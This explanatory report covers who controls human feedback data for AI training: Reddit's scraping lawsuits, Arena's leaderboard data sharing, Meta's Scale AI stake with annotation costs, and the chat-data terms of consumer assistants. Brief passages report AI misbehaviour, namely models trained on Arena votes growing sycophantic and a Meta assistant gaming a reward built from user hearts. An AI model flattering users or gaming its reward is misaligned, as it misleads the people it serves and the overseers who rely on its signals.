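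Reddit's revenue outside advertising, which includes licensing, reached $48 million in the third quarter, up from $43 million in the second and 35% higher than a year earlier. Reddit announced at the same time that it would require people to log in for most content, partly to stop scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Fischer reports that tests would begin outside the United States before the end of the year. Visitors without an account would still see the homepage and could open a particular post from a search result or a shared link. Researchers who want to collect threads in bulk would need an account or Reddit's permission.

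### The suits against scrapers

Reddit has sued companies for taking its posts without a licence. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's programs had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company claimed to have stopped. A footnote in Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in a later case lists the claims against Anthropic as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here Reddit's servers) and unfair competition. Reddit did not claim copyright infringement because it has only a licence to use what its users write.

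Reddit filed the later case in New York in October 2025 against three data-scraping companies, including SerpApi, and one of SerpApi's customers, the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit alleges that these companies copied Reddit text from Google's results pages instead of from Reddit itself. It counted almost three billion such pages in two weeks of July 2025. Google protects the pages with a system called SearchGuard, which tries to distinguish people from programs, partly by giving them small puzzles. Reddit relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Section 1203 lets anyone injured by the bypassing sue, even if they don't own the copyright.

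Perplexity objected that it had only bought scraped data and was too many steps removed from any wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the main claims to proceed. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes his reasoning in *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The defendants had argued that SearchGuard does not control access because anyone can read the same pages, but Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because it set the search parameters and ran the queries.

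The ruling settles only whether the case may continue, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Engelmayer dismissed a separate claim about tools for copying because SearchGuard blocks access to pages but does not control what people do with them afterward. He also dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they amounted to complaints about copying, which federal copyright law already governs. Reddit also brings unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against Anthropic in California. The court there does not have to follow Engelmayer's ruling, but Reddit's contract and trespass claims look safer than those two.

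Reddit's licences helped it in court. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit might have lost money because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence, as other AI companies had. A California court had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi because Google did not describe the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit described its restrictions in detail. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with clearly documented licences will be better placed to sue. Selling data therefore also strengthens a platform's case against people who take it for free, including those who could never have paid.

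The legal risk to researchers who scrape depends largely on which barriers they bypass. In December 2025 another New York judge ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file does not count as bypassing an access control (Sookman, 2025). Researchers whose crawler only ignores robots.txt are therefore fairly safe from section 1201, though they may still breach a contract or infringe copyright. If Reddit wins against SerpApi, researchers whose crawler solves puzzles or poses as a person will face a real risk of liability under it. So will a university team that runs its searches through a service like SerpApi's, since Perplexity allegedly did something similar.

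The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing access controls, so scraping 10,000 pages could cost a small group at least $2 million if a court counted each page as one act. Courts must waive the damages for a non-profit university that proves it had no reason to know it was breaking the law, but this will be harder to prove as such rulings become more widely known. If Reddit loses, scraping search results will carry less risk under section 1201, and the claims in the Anthropic case will matter more.

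A Reddit victory on its contract claim against Anthropic would affect researchers more broadly, because a website's terms can forbid automated copying even where no technical barrier exists. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Meta's terms did not stop a company from scraping public pages while logged out. Requiring accounts would strengthen a contract claim, because anyone who creates an account agrees to the terms and will find it difficult to argue that they do not apply. If Reddit's claim fails, researchers could copy public pages with less fear of legal action from the platform, although users would still hold the copyright in their posts.

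### Users' privacy and users' pay

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that Reddit is trying to enforce rights it does not have over posts that belong to its users and appear on Google's pages. He warns that the same theory would endanger search engines and archives, which also copy pages automatically. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, similarly complained in a statement on PR Newswire (2026) that people posted publicly and in good faith, and Reddit now wants to make money from what they wrote.

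Reddit responds that its licences include protections for users, which scrapers do not accept. Its best example is deletion. Someone who writes about addiction or a miscarriage may later delete the post, but a scraped copy survives. Engelmayer gave this weight when he found that Reddit had plausibly alleged harm to its reputation, since people may write less openly about such subjects if they cannot delete their posts. The same concern applies to open research datasets, which can preserve deleted posts for as long as anyone keeps a copy. But Reddit need not exclude researchers altogether, because a secure facility could update its copy every day to remove deleted posts. The licences do not fully solve the problem either, since deleting a post from a licensed dataset does not remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

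Reddit's position on payment is weaker. It tells the courts that AI companies worth billions of dollars should pay for human conversation, but it has not announced any plan to share the licence fees with the people who wrote the posts. Even if Reddit divided the fees equally among its 130 million daily users, the $130 million a year that Google and OpenAI reportedly pay would come to about a dollar each.

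## Arena: who gets the votes that rank AI models

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets people use AI models for free in return for judging them. Unlike Reddit users, whose votes on one another's comments were later used by AI companies, Arena's visitors know that they are judging AI models. By June 2026 they had cast more than 82 million votes. Developers and journalists treat the ranking based on these votes as a measure of which models people like best. Users' conversations with the models are also useful for training, and some developers have received far more of these conversations than others.

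### From two answers to a ranking

Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, but Arena gives each model a single score for all its answers. It scales the scores so that, leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time and one with an 11-point lead about 52%. Small leads are hard to detect because a score is still uncertain by roughly 20 points in either direction after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many votes.

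For this calculation, Arena needs only the names of the two models and the result. A developer that wants to improve a model also needs the questions and answers. Arena usually runs a commercial model by sending each question to the developer's servers, so the developer can record the question. It sees the vote and the rival's answer only if Arena shares them.

### From student project to company

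Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in May 2023 as part of LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described its method when the site had 240,000 votes. In 2023, the group released 33,000 conversations with votes, which it presented as valuable because preference data was expensive and rarely open. It cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model, data that outsiders could not obtain.

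The organisers turned the project into a company in spring 2025 and raised $100 million. LMArena promised at the time that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how visitors judge models. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million, in a round that the University of California's investment arm co-led. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by LMArena's law firm, Cooley, puts the company's value after the round at $1.7 billion. The company shortened its name to Arena later that month.

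Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was more than $100 million by June 2026, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. It was $30 million around the start of the year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that this income depends on customers' usage and does not recur automatically, so customers could cut back quickly. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

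Arena has an unusual advantage over annotation vendors. As Asplund notes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, its visitors judge answers for free, partly because they can try unreleased models.

Unlike the seller in the worked example of an exclusive sale, Arena would probably lose money by choosing a single customer. Few people would care about a ranking of only one laboratory's models, and other laboratories would have little reason to send their models to a site that a competitor controlled. Even a site that deals with every laboratory, however, can give some of them much more data than others.

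### Who received the conversations

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated who gets the votes on Arena. They combined Arena's published votes with records held by Cohere, an AI company that had entered models, and with battles (comparisons between two models) that they had sampled from the site. Their audit ran from January 2024 to April 2025 and covered two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers.

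OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received an estimated 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories (about 0.9%), including the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

These shares count the battles that each developer's models took part in. Each battle involves two models, so two developers can receive the same question, and the shares do not show whether either developer trained on it. Part of the gap arose because large companies had more models on the site, but Singh and colleagues identified several other causes, most of them under Arena's control.

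One way developers can collect more prompts is by privately testing unreleased models under codenames, since each extra version brings in more. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because the team identified each model's developer by asking the model.

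Arena also decided how often to show each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day. The highest figure for xAI was 22.0%, and for Reka, a small start-up, 3.3%. A model that Arena stops showing receives no votes. The team found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. These removals affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, so they contributed less to the gap than private testing or sampling.

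Access to data also depended on who ran the model. A developer that used its own servers saw every question sent to its models. A group that had only released a model's weights, as universities often do, usually relied on another company to run it. The group then had to use public data or ask Arena, whose policy was to share at most 20% of the battles involving the group's models.

### What training on the data achieved

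To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, each with the same training budget. Arena battles supplied none of the training examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

The team then gave each copy the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers built from difficult questions asked on the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

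| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The much-quoted 112% gain is a relative increase in the win rate against Llama, from 23.5% to 49.9%, so the copy with the most Arena data only drew level. No human voted in the experiment. The models also scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which suggests that they had learned to handle Arena's kind of question without becoming more capable overall.

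Singh and colleagues defended ArenaHard as a substitute because its ranking of models had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. This support is weaker than it seems because the correlation was measured across existing models. It could break down for a model newly trained on Arena's questions, since GPT-4o may rate such a model more highly than people would.

Separate evidence suggests that having recent questions helps developers. Of the questions that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-copies. A developer with many of one month's questions has therefore already seen some of the questions that will be used to test its models the next month.

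Voters' preferences also matter for alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters tend to favour agreement, so a developer that trains its model to rank higher may make it more sycophantic. Outsiders need access to the conversations to find out whether this has happened.

### Arena's reply

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and another was at the Allen Institute, one of the laboratories with a small share. The project began after Cohere noticed that Arena was showing one of its models less often than proprietary ones. The authors disclosed this history, but it is still a good reason to check their claims closely. Arena disputed several of those claims soon after the paper appeared.

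Arena objected that the paper had put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences are more restrictive. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains. But Llama belongs to Meta and Gemma to Google, so open models can have a large share of the data even if universities have a tiny one.

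The two sides disagree more about how much private testing inflates scores. A developer that enters many versions and publishes only the best result will benefit from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their main text. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected this gain to disappear as new votes came in.

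Singh and colleagues had also entered two identical copies of a model on the real site, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena replied that the uncertainty ranges around these scores overlapped. That is correct, and a 17-point difference can be expected from chance. A developer that can discard the lower-scoring copy still gains a little, but Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect.

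Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems could handle, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also pointed to a policy on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024, but promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier one had not made this clear. Being allowed to test many versions is also of limited use to a university group that cannot afford to train 27 of them.

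Arena's objection to the 112% figure is sound, because the figure came from a fixed test with an AI judge and so does not measure a gain on Arena. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the 62.8% share or the 68-fold gap, and it confirmed one cause of the unequal access by explaining that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The finding that access was unequal therefore still holds, but the estimates of how much this distorted the ranking are much less certain.

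Arena also agreed to publish a list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### The case for releasing everything

Singh and colleagues had recommended a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) argued that limits would leave the advantage largely in place. Companies would keep the data they already had, those with more models would continue to collect faster, and the richest could buy preference data elsewhere. If Arena released all its data, every developer would start with the same large collection, and whatever a rich laboratory added would matter less.

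One worry is that everyone would then train for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this, but thinks it is fair for developers to practise the task if they all have the same material. He also thinks the added pressure would force people to ask how much they care who comes top.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Arena holds more than 700 million conversations, and automatic tools for removing personal details will miss some. Since the proposal, Arena has also begun to sell analyses of its visitors' feedback, so it now has more to lose by giving the data away. Releasing the data after a delay might reduce this commercial conflict. Developers who want to climb the ranking need recent questions, but a safety group studying whether people vote for flattery could learn a lot from conversations that are a year old.

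### What Arena promised and what it has released

In 2025 Arena moved part of the way towards this proposal. The 2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena now marks as out of date, committed it to publishing every vote used for the public leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) replaced this with a looser commitment.

| | 2025 policy | April 2026 policy |
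|---|---|---|
| For the public | All model names and votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July 2025; possibly some conversations, if users consented | "Portions" of the data, from time to time |
| For developers testing unreleased models | The rating and up to 20% of the votes; on request, data that includes their model's answers | The results and "conversation data", with no limit given |

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the 2026 terms on data, which let developers ask for conversations, as they already could in 2025. Under the 2026 rules, at least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena does not give the actual proportion.

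The new wording does not prove that Arena now publishes less. It means that Arena no longer commits itself to publishing every vote. Its releases over the years include the following:

| Date | Contents |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 33,000 conversations with votes |
| May 2024 | More than 55,000 conversations with votes, for a contest to predict people's choices |
| By April 2025 | About 100,000 votes with prompts, and 1.9 million votes without any text |
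| July 2025 | 140,000 votes with full conversations |
| 2026 | The full history of published leaderboards |

LMSYS offered $100,000 in prizes for the 2024 contest, in which entrants effectively had to build reward models. The July 2025 release is more useful for safety research. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists its licence as CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone train on the data, publish findings and share copies if they credit the source. Researchers have far more freedom to repeat someone else's experiment with this data than with Reddit's posts or LMSYS-Chat-1M.

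Researchers also need the full text, not just a list of winners and losers, to study longer conversations. When a visitor continues after voting, Arena draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena (2025) found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but that the drop was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

The 140,000 votes date from April to July 2025 and equal about 0.2% of the 82 million that Arena had collected a year later. LMArena did not present them as the complete set behind the leaderboard. The 2026 release, as Arena describes it, contains published scores but no individual votes. An outsider could not recompute the current ranking from either release, although Arena says in its 2026 policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data.

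Researchers can also apply for more data. In February 2026 Arena announced grants of up to $50,000 per academic project, about a tenth of what Lambert estimates for a small annotation contract, and said that selected projects might also receive data under agreements with it. The programme invites work that "rigorously examines existing approaches", but Arena would choose which of its critics receive data. Singh and colleagues were able to carry out their audit partly because Cohere had its own records and they had collected more data from the site themselves.

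Independent checks will matter more if people begin to rely on Arena for evidence about safety. In October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index. The index covers actions nobody requested, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A safety group would need to read the conversations to test whether Arena has classified such cases correctly.

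### Yupp and the pull towards one site

Yupp, a rival comparison site, opened in June 2025 and had closed by March 2026. a16z crypto, one of its backers, wrote in *Investing in Yupp* that it hoped the site would become "the default evaluation layer for the future of AI" and share the rewards with the people who gave feedback. According to Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, Yupp had 1.3 million users and collected millions of preferences a month.

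Such votes may well collect on one site, because visitors want to try unreleased models and developers bring those models to the site with the most visitors. A bigger site can also rank models more precisely, but this advantage shrinks as sites grow. The prestige of the best-known ranking probably matters more than the added precision.

Yupp's failure fits this explanation only in part. Arena's total grew from about three million votes in April 2025 to 82 million in June 2026, or between five and six million a month. Yupp may not have been far behind, so it probably did not close for lack of votes. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed a lack of "product market fit", which AI Directory explains as too few people wanting to use the product and pay for it. Developers that already had Arena's feedback may have seen little reason to buy more from Yupp, but Gupta's explanation would also fit a business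 that was too expensive to run. We can't tell from one closure whether the market has room for two such companies.

Small research groups now have fewer places to ask for conversation data. If Arena refuses a university's request for recent conversations, the university can no longer turn to Yupp. It would have to make do with Arena's older releases or a public collection such as the French state's compar:IA, or pay annotators itself.

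## Scale AI and Meta: who can buy paid human judgement

A research group that cannot get votes or conversations from a platform can pay people to judge answers, usually through an annotation vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, and several of Meta's rivals moved work to other vendors, of which there were plenty. A university with $50,000 has a harder time buying judgements, because a modest set of expert comparisons can cost several times that.

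### What a vendor sells

A laboratory that wants its assistant to give better answers about tax might send a vendor a set of questions, two answers to each from the model it is training, and guidelines on what makes an answer good. The vendor would recruit and test accountants, record which answer they prefer, check a sample of their choices and return the preference data. Mercor, one such vendor, also supplies example answers, grading rubrics, model evaluations and simulated training environments, according to Contrary Research.

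The price of human judgement depends mostly on who provides it. For simple image labelling, Scale has a plan with no minimum order that charges two cents an image and six cents an annotation, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Experts cost far more, and Sacra puts average pay at Mercor above $85 an hour. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). An hour of expert time therefore costs the customer about $85 ÷ 2/3, or $127.50.

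Annotators usually sign away their rights to the data they produce. The customer receives the data but often has no right to publish it, because a free copy would compete with the vendor's next sale and reveal the vendor's methods to other vendors. The customer also doesn't want the vendor to resell the data to a competitor.

A buyer can sometimes negotiate better terms. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers rated by annotators hired through Scale. Its licence lets anyone train on the data and share it. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, so it benefits when more people can train them. A company whose main product is an assistant has less reason to ask for such terms.

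### What Meta bought and why customers left

Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale, in a deal that valued the company at more than $29 billion. The shares carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory but stayed on Scale's board, according to Public Citizen's *FTC Should Investigate Meta-Scale AI Deal*.

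Google was Scale's largest customer. According to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict, it spent about $150 million there in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google intended to leave after the deal and had begun talking to Scale's competitors, according to the same report.

OpenAI's departure is harder to attribute to Meta. Just after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, signalled that it would keep working with Scale. About a week later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. A spokesperson said OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that Scale lacked the expertise it needed for more advanced models. If so, Scale was already losing the confidence of a major customer before Meta invested.

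Customers feared that their research priorities and plans would reach Meta, according to the Reuters reporting summarised by Storyboard18. A vendor that receives ten thousand questions about tax, for example, can tell that the laboratory is working on tax, and it can learn from the guidelines how the laboratory wants its assistant to behave. If the answers come from an unreleased model, the vendor can also see how good that model is. If they come from an old and a new version, it can see from the annotators' choices how much the model has improved.

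Scale's own staff describe the data in similar terms. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on the company's website, Fenkell (2026) writes that such data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". He was explaining why Scale does not sell to Chinese labs, but Google could reasonably have had the same worry about a vendor that Meta half owned.

Using an independent vendor closes only one route by which a customer's plans can leak. Attackers compromised Mercor in March 2026 through its software supply chain. Meta, then a Mercor customer, paused its work there and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Vendors also have difficulty showing outside researchers their files, because the files would reveal their customers' plans.

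### Did Meta's rivals lose their supply?

Public Citizen and eleven other groups predicted foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input they need. In a letter, they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, to investigate. They argued that Meta now had the ability and incentive to keep competitors from using Scale, and could raise those competitors' costs and slow their research.

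That incentive is weaker if Meta's competitors could easily switch to another vendor. Sacra puts Scale's gross margin at 50% or more, so Google's planned $200 million would have left at least $100 million after the direct cost of the work. Meta's 49% share of that would be at least $49 million. This would be a small loss for Meta if losing Scale set Google back by a year, but if Google could hire another vendor within weeks, Meta would gain almost nothing by giving the money up.

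What happened next looks more like the second case. There is no public evidence that Scale turned away Meta's rivals, and its managers tried to keep them as customers. In November 2025 its finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was not captive to Meta, though he would not discuss particular customers (Newsio, 2025). The deal is therefore a poor example of exclusivity, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list it among the three exclusive deals they found.

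Surge AI, another large supplier, had already passed Scale in 2024, with revenue above $1 billion and just 110 employees, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Within weeks of the Meta deal, Surge hired advisers to raise up to $1 billion and take advantage of Scale's loss of customers, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. Besides Scale and Mercor, Meta also worked with Surge, according to Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026).

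Scale's competitors have since grown quickly:

| Vendor | Before or around the deal | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Aims for more than $1 billion in 2026 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Mercor | $34.6 million a year at the end of 2024 | $2 billion a year in June 2026 |
| Handshake | $5–10 million a year in 2025 | Nearly $1 billion a year in 2026 |

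Mercor's and Handshake's figures are annualised, and Handshake's covers only its AI training business, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* and a companion article. Moreau is the only source for Surge's 2025 revenue. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October, above the $2.8 billion the company had forecast for the end of the year. Sacra also estimates the 2024 revenue of Turing, an older vendor, at $300 million.

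These totals overstate what the vendors keep. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) estimates that Handshake kept about $450 million of $1.1 billion after paying its contractors. Demand for expert work was rising anyway, so the totals also don't show where Google's $200 million went. They do show that a laboratory leaving Scale had several other vendors to choose from. New companies are still entering the market. AfterQuery, another data company, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

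Rivals may still have paid more. TBPN Digest says Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates. If Google had moved all its planned work there at twice Scale's price, $200 million would have bought half as much work. Surge's customers presumably thought its data was better, and Google no doubt negotiated its own price. No public figures show what the switch cost.

Scale suffered most. In July 2025 it cut about 200 employees (14% of its workforce) and 500 contractors (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). A year later it hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. By then its business building AI applications for companies was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026).

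In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people from the team that supplies data to leading laboratories. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers. If that is right, either the two companies never fully left Scale or they have since brought some of their work back.

Faisal also says that the biggest laboratories are doing more of their data work in-house, but gives no figures. Vendors' growth suggests that any such shift has so far added to outside purchases rather than replaced them. The shift still matters for small research groups, because a vendor that has built a team of doctors for one laboratory can offer that team to a university the next month, while a laboratory that employs the doctors itself has no reason to share them.

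### The response from regulators

US law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before many large mergers. Public Citizen and its allies argued that Meta had chosen a non-controlling stake just under 50% to avoid having to notify them. The deal also resembled an acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders instead of buying the whole business. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

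The next month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Department of Justice to block or reverse such deals where they broke the law, and gave Scale as an example. They cited a federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any arrangement companies use to avoid notification and to judge the substance of the transaction.

Ferguson sounded less certain by June. He told MLex (2026) that the FTC was studying whether its existing powers were enough and that completed deals were hard to unwind. He did not mention Scale, and no public case against the deal has followed.

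Regulators challenging the deal would also have to explain why Meta's rivals needed Scale when they replaced it so easily. The information problem gives regulators a better argument, because Google had reason to leave its chosen vendor even if Meta never interfered. But undoing the deal would mostly help companies that can already afford several vendors. A safety group would gain one more independent supplier, probably at about the same price.

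### What 10,000 comparisons would cost

If a university wanted experts to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and each expert needed 15 minutes per pair to read the question and both answers, check the facts and choose, the work would take 2,500 hours. Through a vendor charging $127.50 an hour, it would cost about $319,000, or about $32 per comparison.

Ordinary annotators are cheaper. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, according to its paper on the model, and the estimate that Arena's founders cited put their cost at about $8 million. That comes to about $5.70 each in 2023, although the estimate may have started from an assumed price per comparison.

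| Way of buying 10,000 comparisons | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the estimated Llama 2 price | 10,000 × $5.70 | $57,000 |
| Experts through a vendor, 5 minutes each | 833 hours × $127.50 | $106,000 |
| Experts through a vendor, 15 minutes each | 2,500 hours × $127.50 | $319,000 |
| The same, with three experts per pair | 7,500 hours × $127.50 | $956,000 |
| Experts hired directly, 15 minutes each | 2,500 hours × $85 | $212,500 |

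Collecting three judgements on each pair of responses instead of one triples the cost, but it lets researchers distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. They may well need to do this if they are studying whose values a reward model learns.

The vendor may also refuse an order this small. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, which is more than the cost in every row except the one with three experts. A university that had to spend that much for 10,000 comparisons would pay $50 for each. Scale's old image plan suggests that vendors can serve small customers when a website handles the whole order, but recruiting and testing accountants for a single project takes staff time whatever the project's size.

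The university's business would also make little difference to a vendor's revenue. According to The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind assistants. The university's $319,000 would have added about 0.05% to that total. Google's planned 2025 budget at Scale would have paid for more than 600 datasets of this size.

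Some safety questions would require more than 10,000 comparisons. The retraining experiments on OLMo 3 needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the released model's sycophancy. At $32 each, that many expert comparisons would cost $2.4 million, and even at the Llama 2 price they would cost about $430,000. Labels from a model would be far cheaper, but they would not show what people prefer.

Hiring experts directly would save the university about a third of the vendor's price, but its own staff would have to find them, test them and check that they weren't getting their answers from a chatbot. The university could also share a contract with others. Twenty universities splitting a $500,000 order would pay $25,000 each, half the largest grant Arena offers, and all of them could use the roughly 15,700 expert comparisons it would buy. As the customer, they could also insist before signing on the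 right to publish the data.

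## Conversations with assistants, and xAI's lawsuit over iPhone prompts

A company that runs a popular assistant gets much of its human feedback data for free, because users rate, correct and abandon answers as they talk. Users sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The next month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that building ChatGPT into the iPhone had given OpenAI billions of prompts that no rival could get. Outside researchers see almost none of these conversations, whichever company gets them.

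### How a chat becomes feedback

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She can rate the answer or choose between two drafts, but she can also give feedback less directly. If she asks for a new version and copies it, the company can guess that she liked it better. If she types "I rent a room, not the whole flat", she explains the mistake. If she closes the window, the company can't tell from the log whether she sent the letter or gave up.

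Users often type corrections when they chat with assistants. In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend read a sample of the LMSYS conversations and found explicit feedback in up to 30% of them. They then extracted such feedback automatically from over a million chats, and models trained on it beat the untrained versions. A year later, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found in their experiments that training on users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The complaints were most useful when the user's first prompt had been clear.

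Button presses are easier to interpret, but they come only from people who bother to press them, and they record how an answer felt at the time. In 2025 a team at Meta led by Eric Han trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn a heart from users. When the team optimised an assistant strongly for this score, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the assistant also began to game the reward.

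### What the terms allow

The four largest American consumer assistants all train on users' chats. These were the main terms for personal accounts in late 2025:

| Assistant | Can users refuse training? | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, with a setting that is on by default | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, with a setting that new terms asked every user to review | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days after deletion |
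| Gemini (Google) | Yes, by turning off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that a reviewer has read; 72 hours with activity off |
| Meta AI (Meta) | No general setting; people in the EU and UK can object | No fixed period, though users can delete chats |

All four make exceptions, such as for legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't train on business customers' conversations by default. If an OpenAI user who has turned training off rates a response, for example with a thumbs up, the company may still train on the whole conversation.

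Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. The pop-up announcing the change had the training switch already turned on, so people who quickly clicked through it agreed to training and five-year storage. A Stanford team led by Jennifer King compared the privacy documents of six American developers that year and found that all six appeared to train on chats by default.

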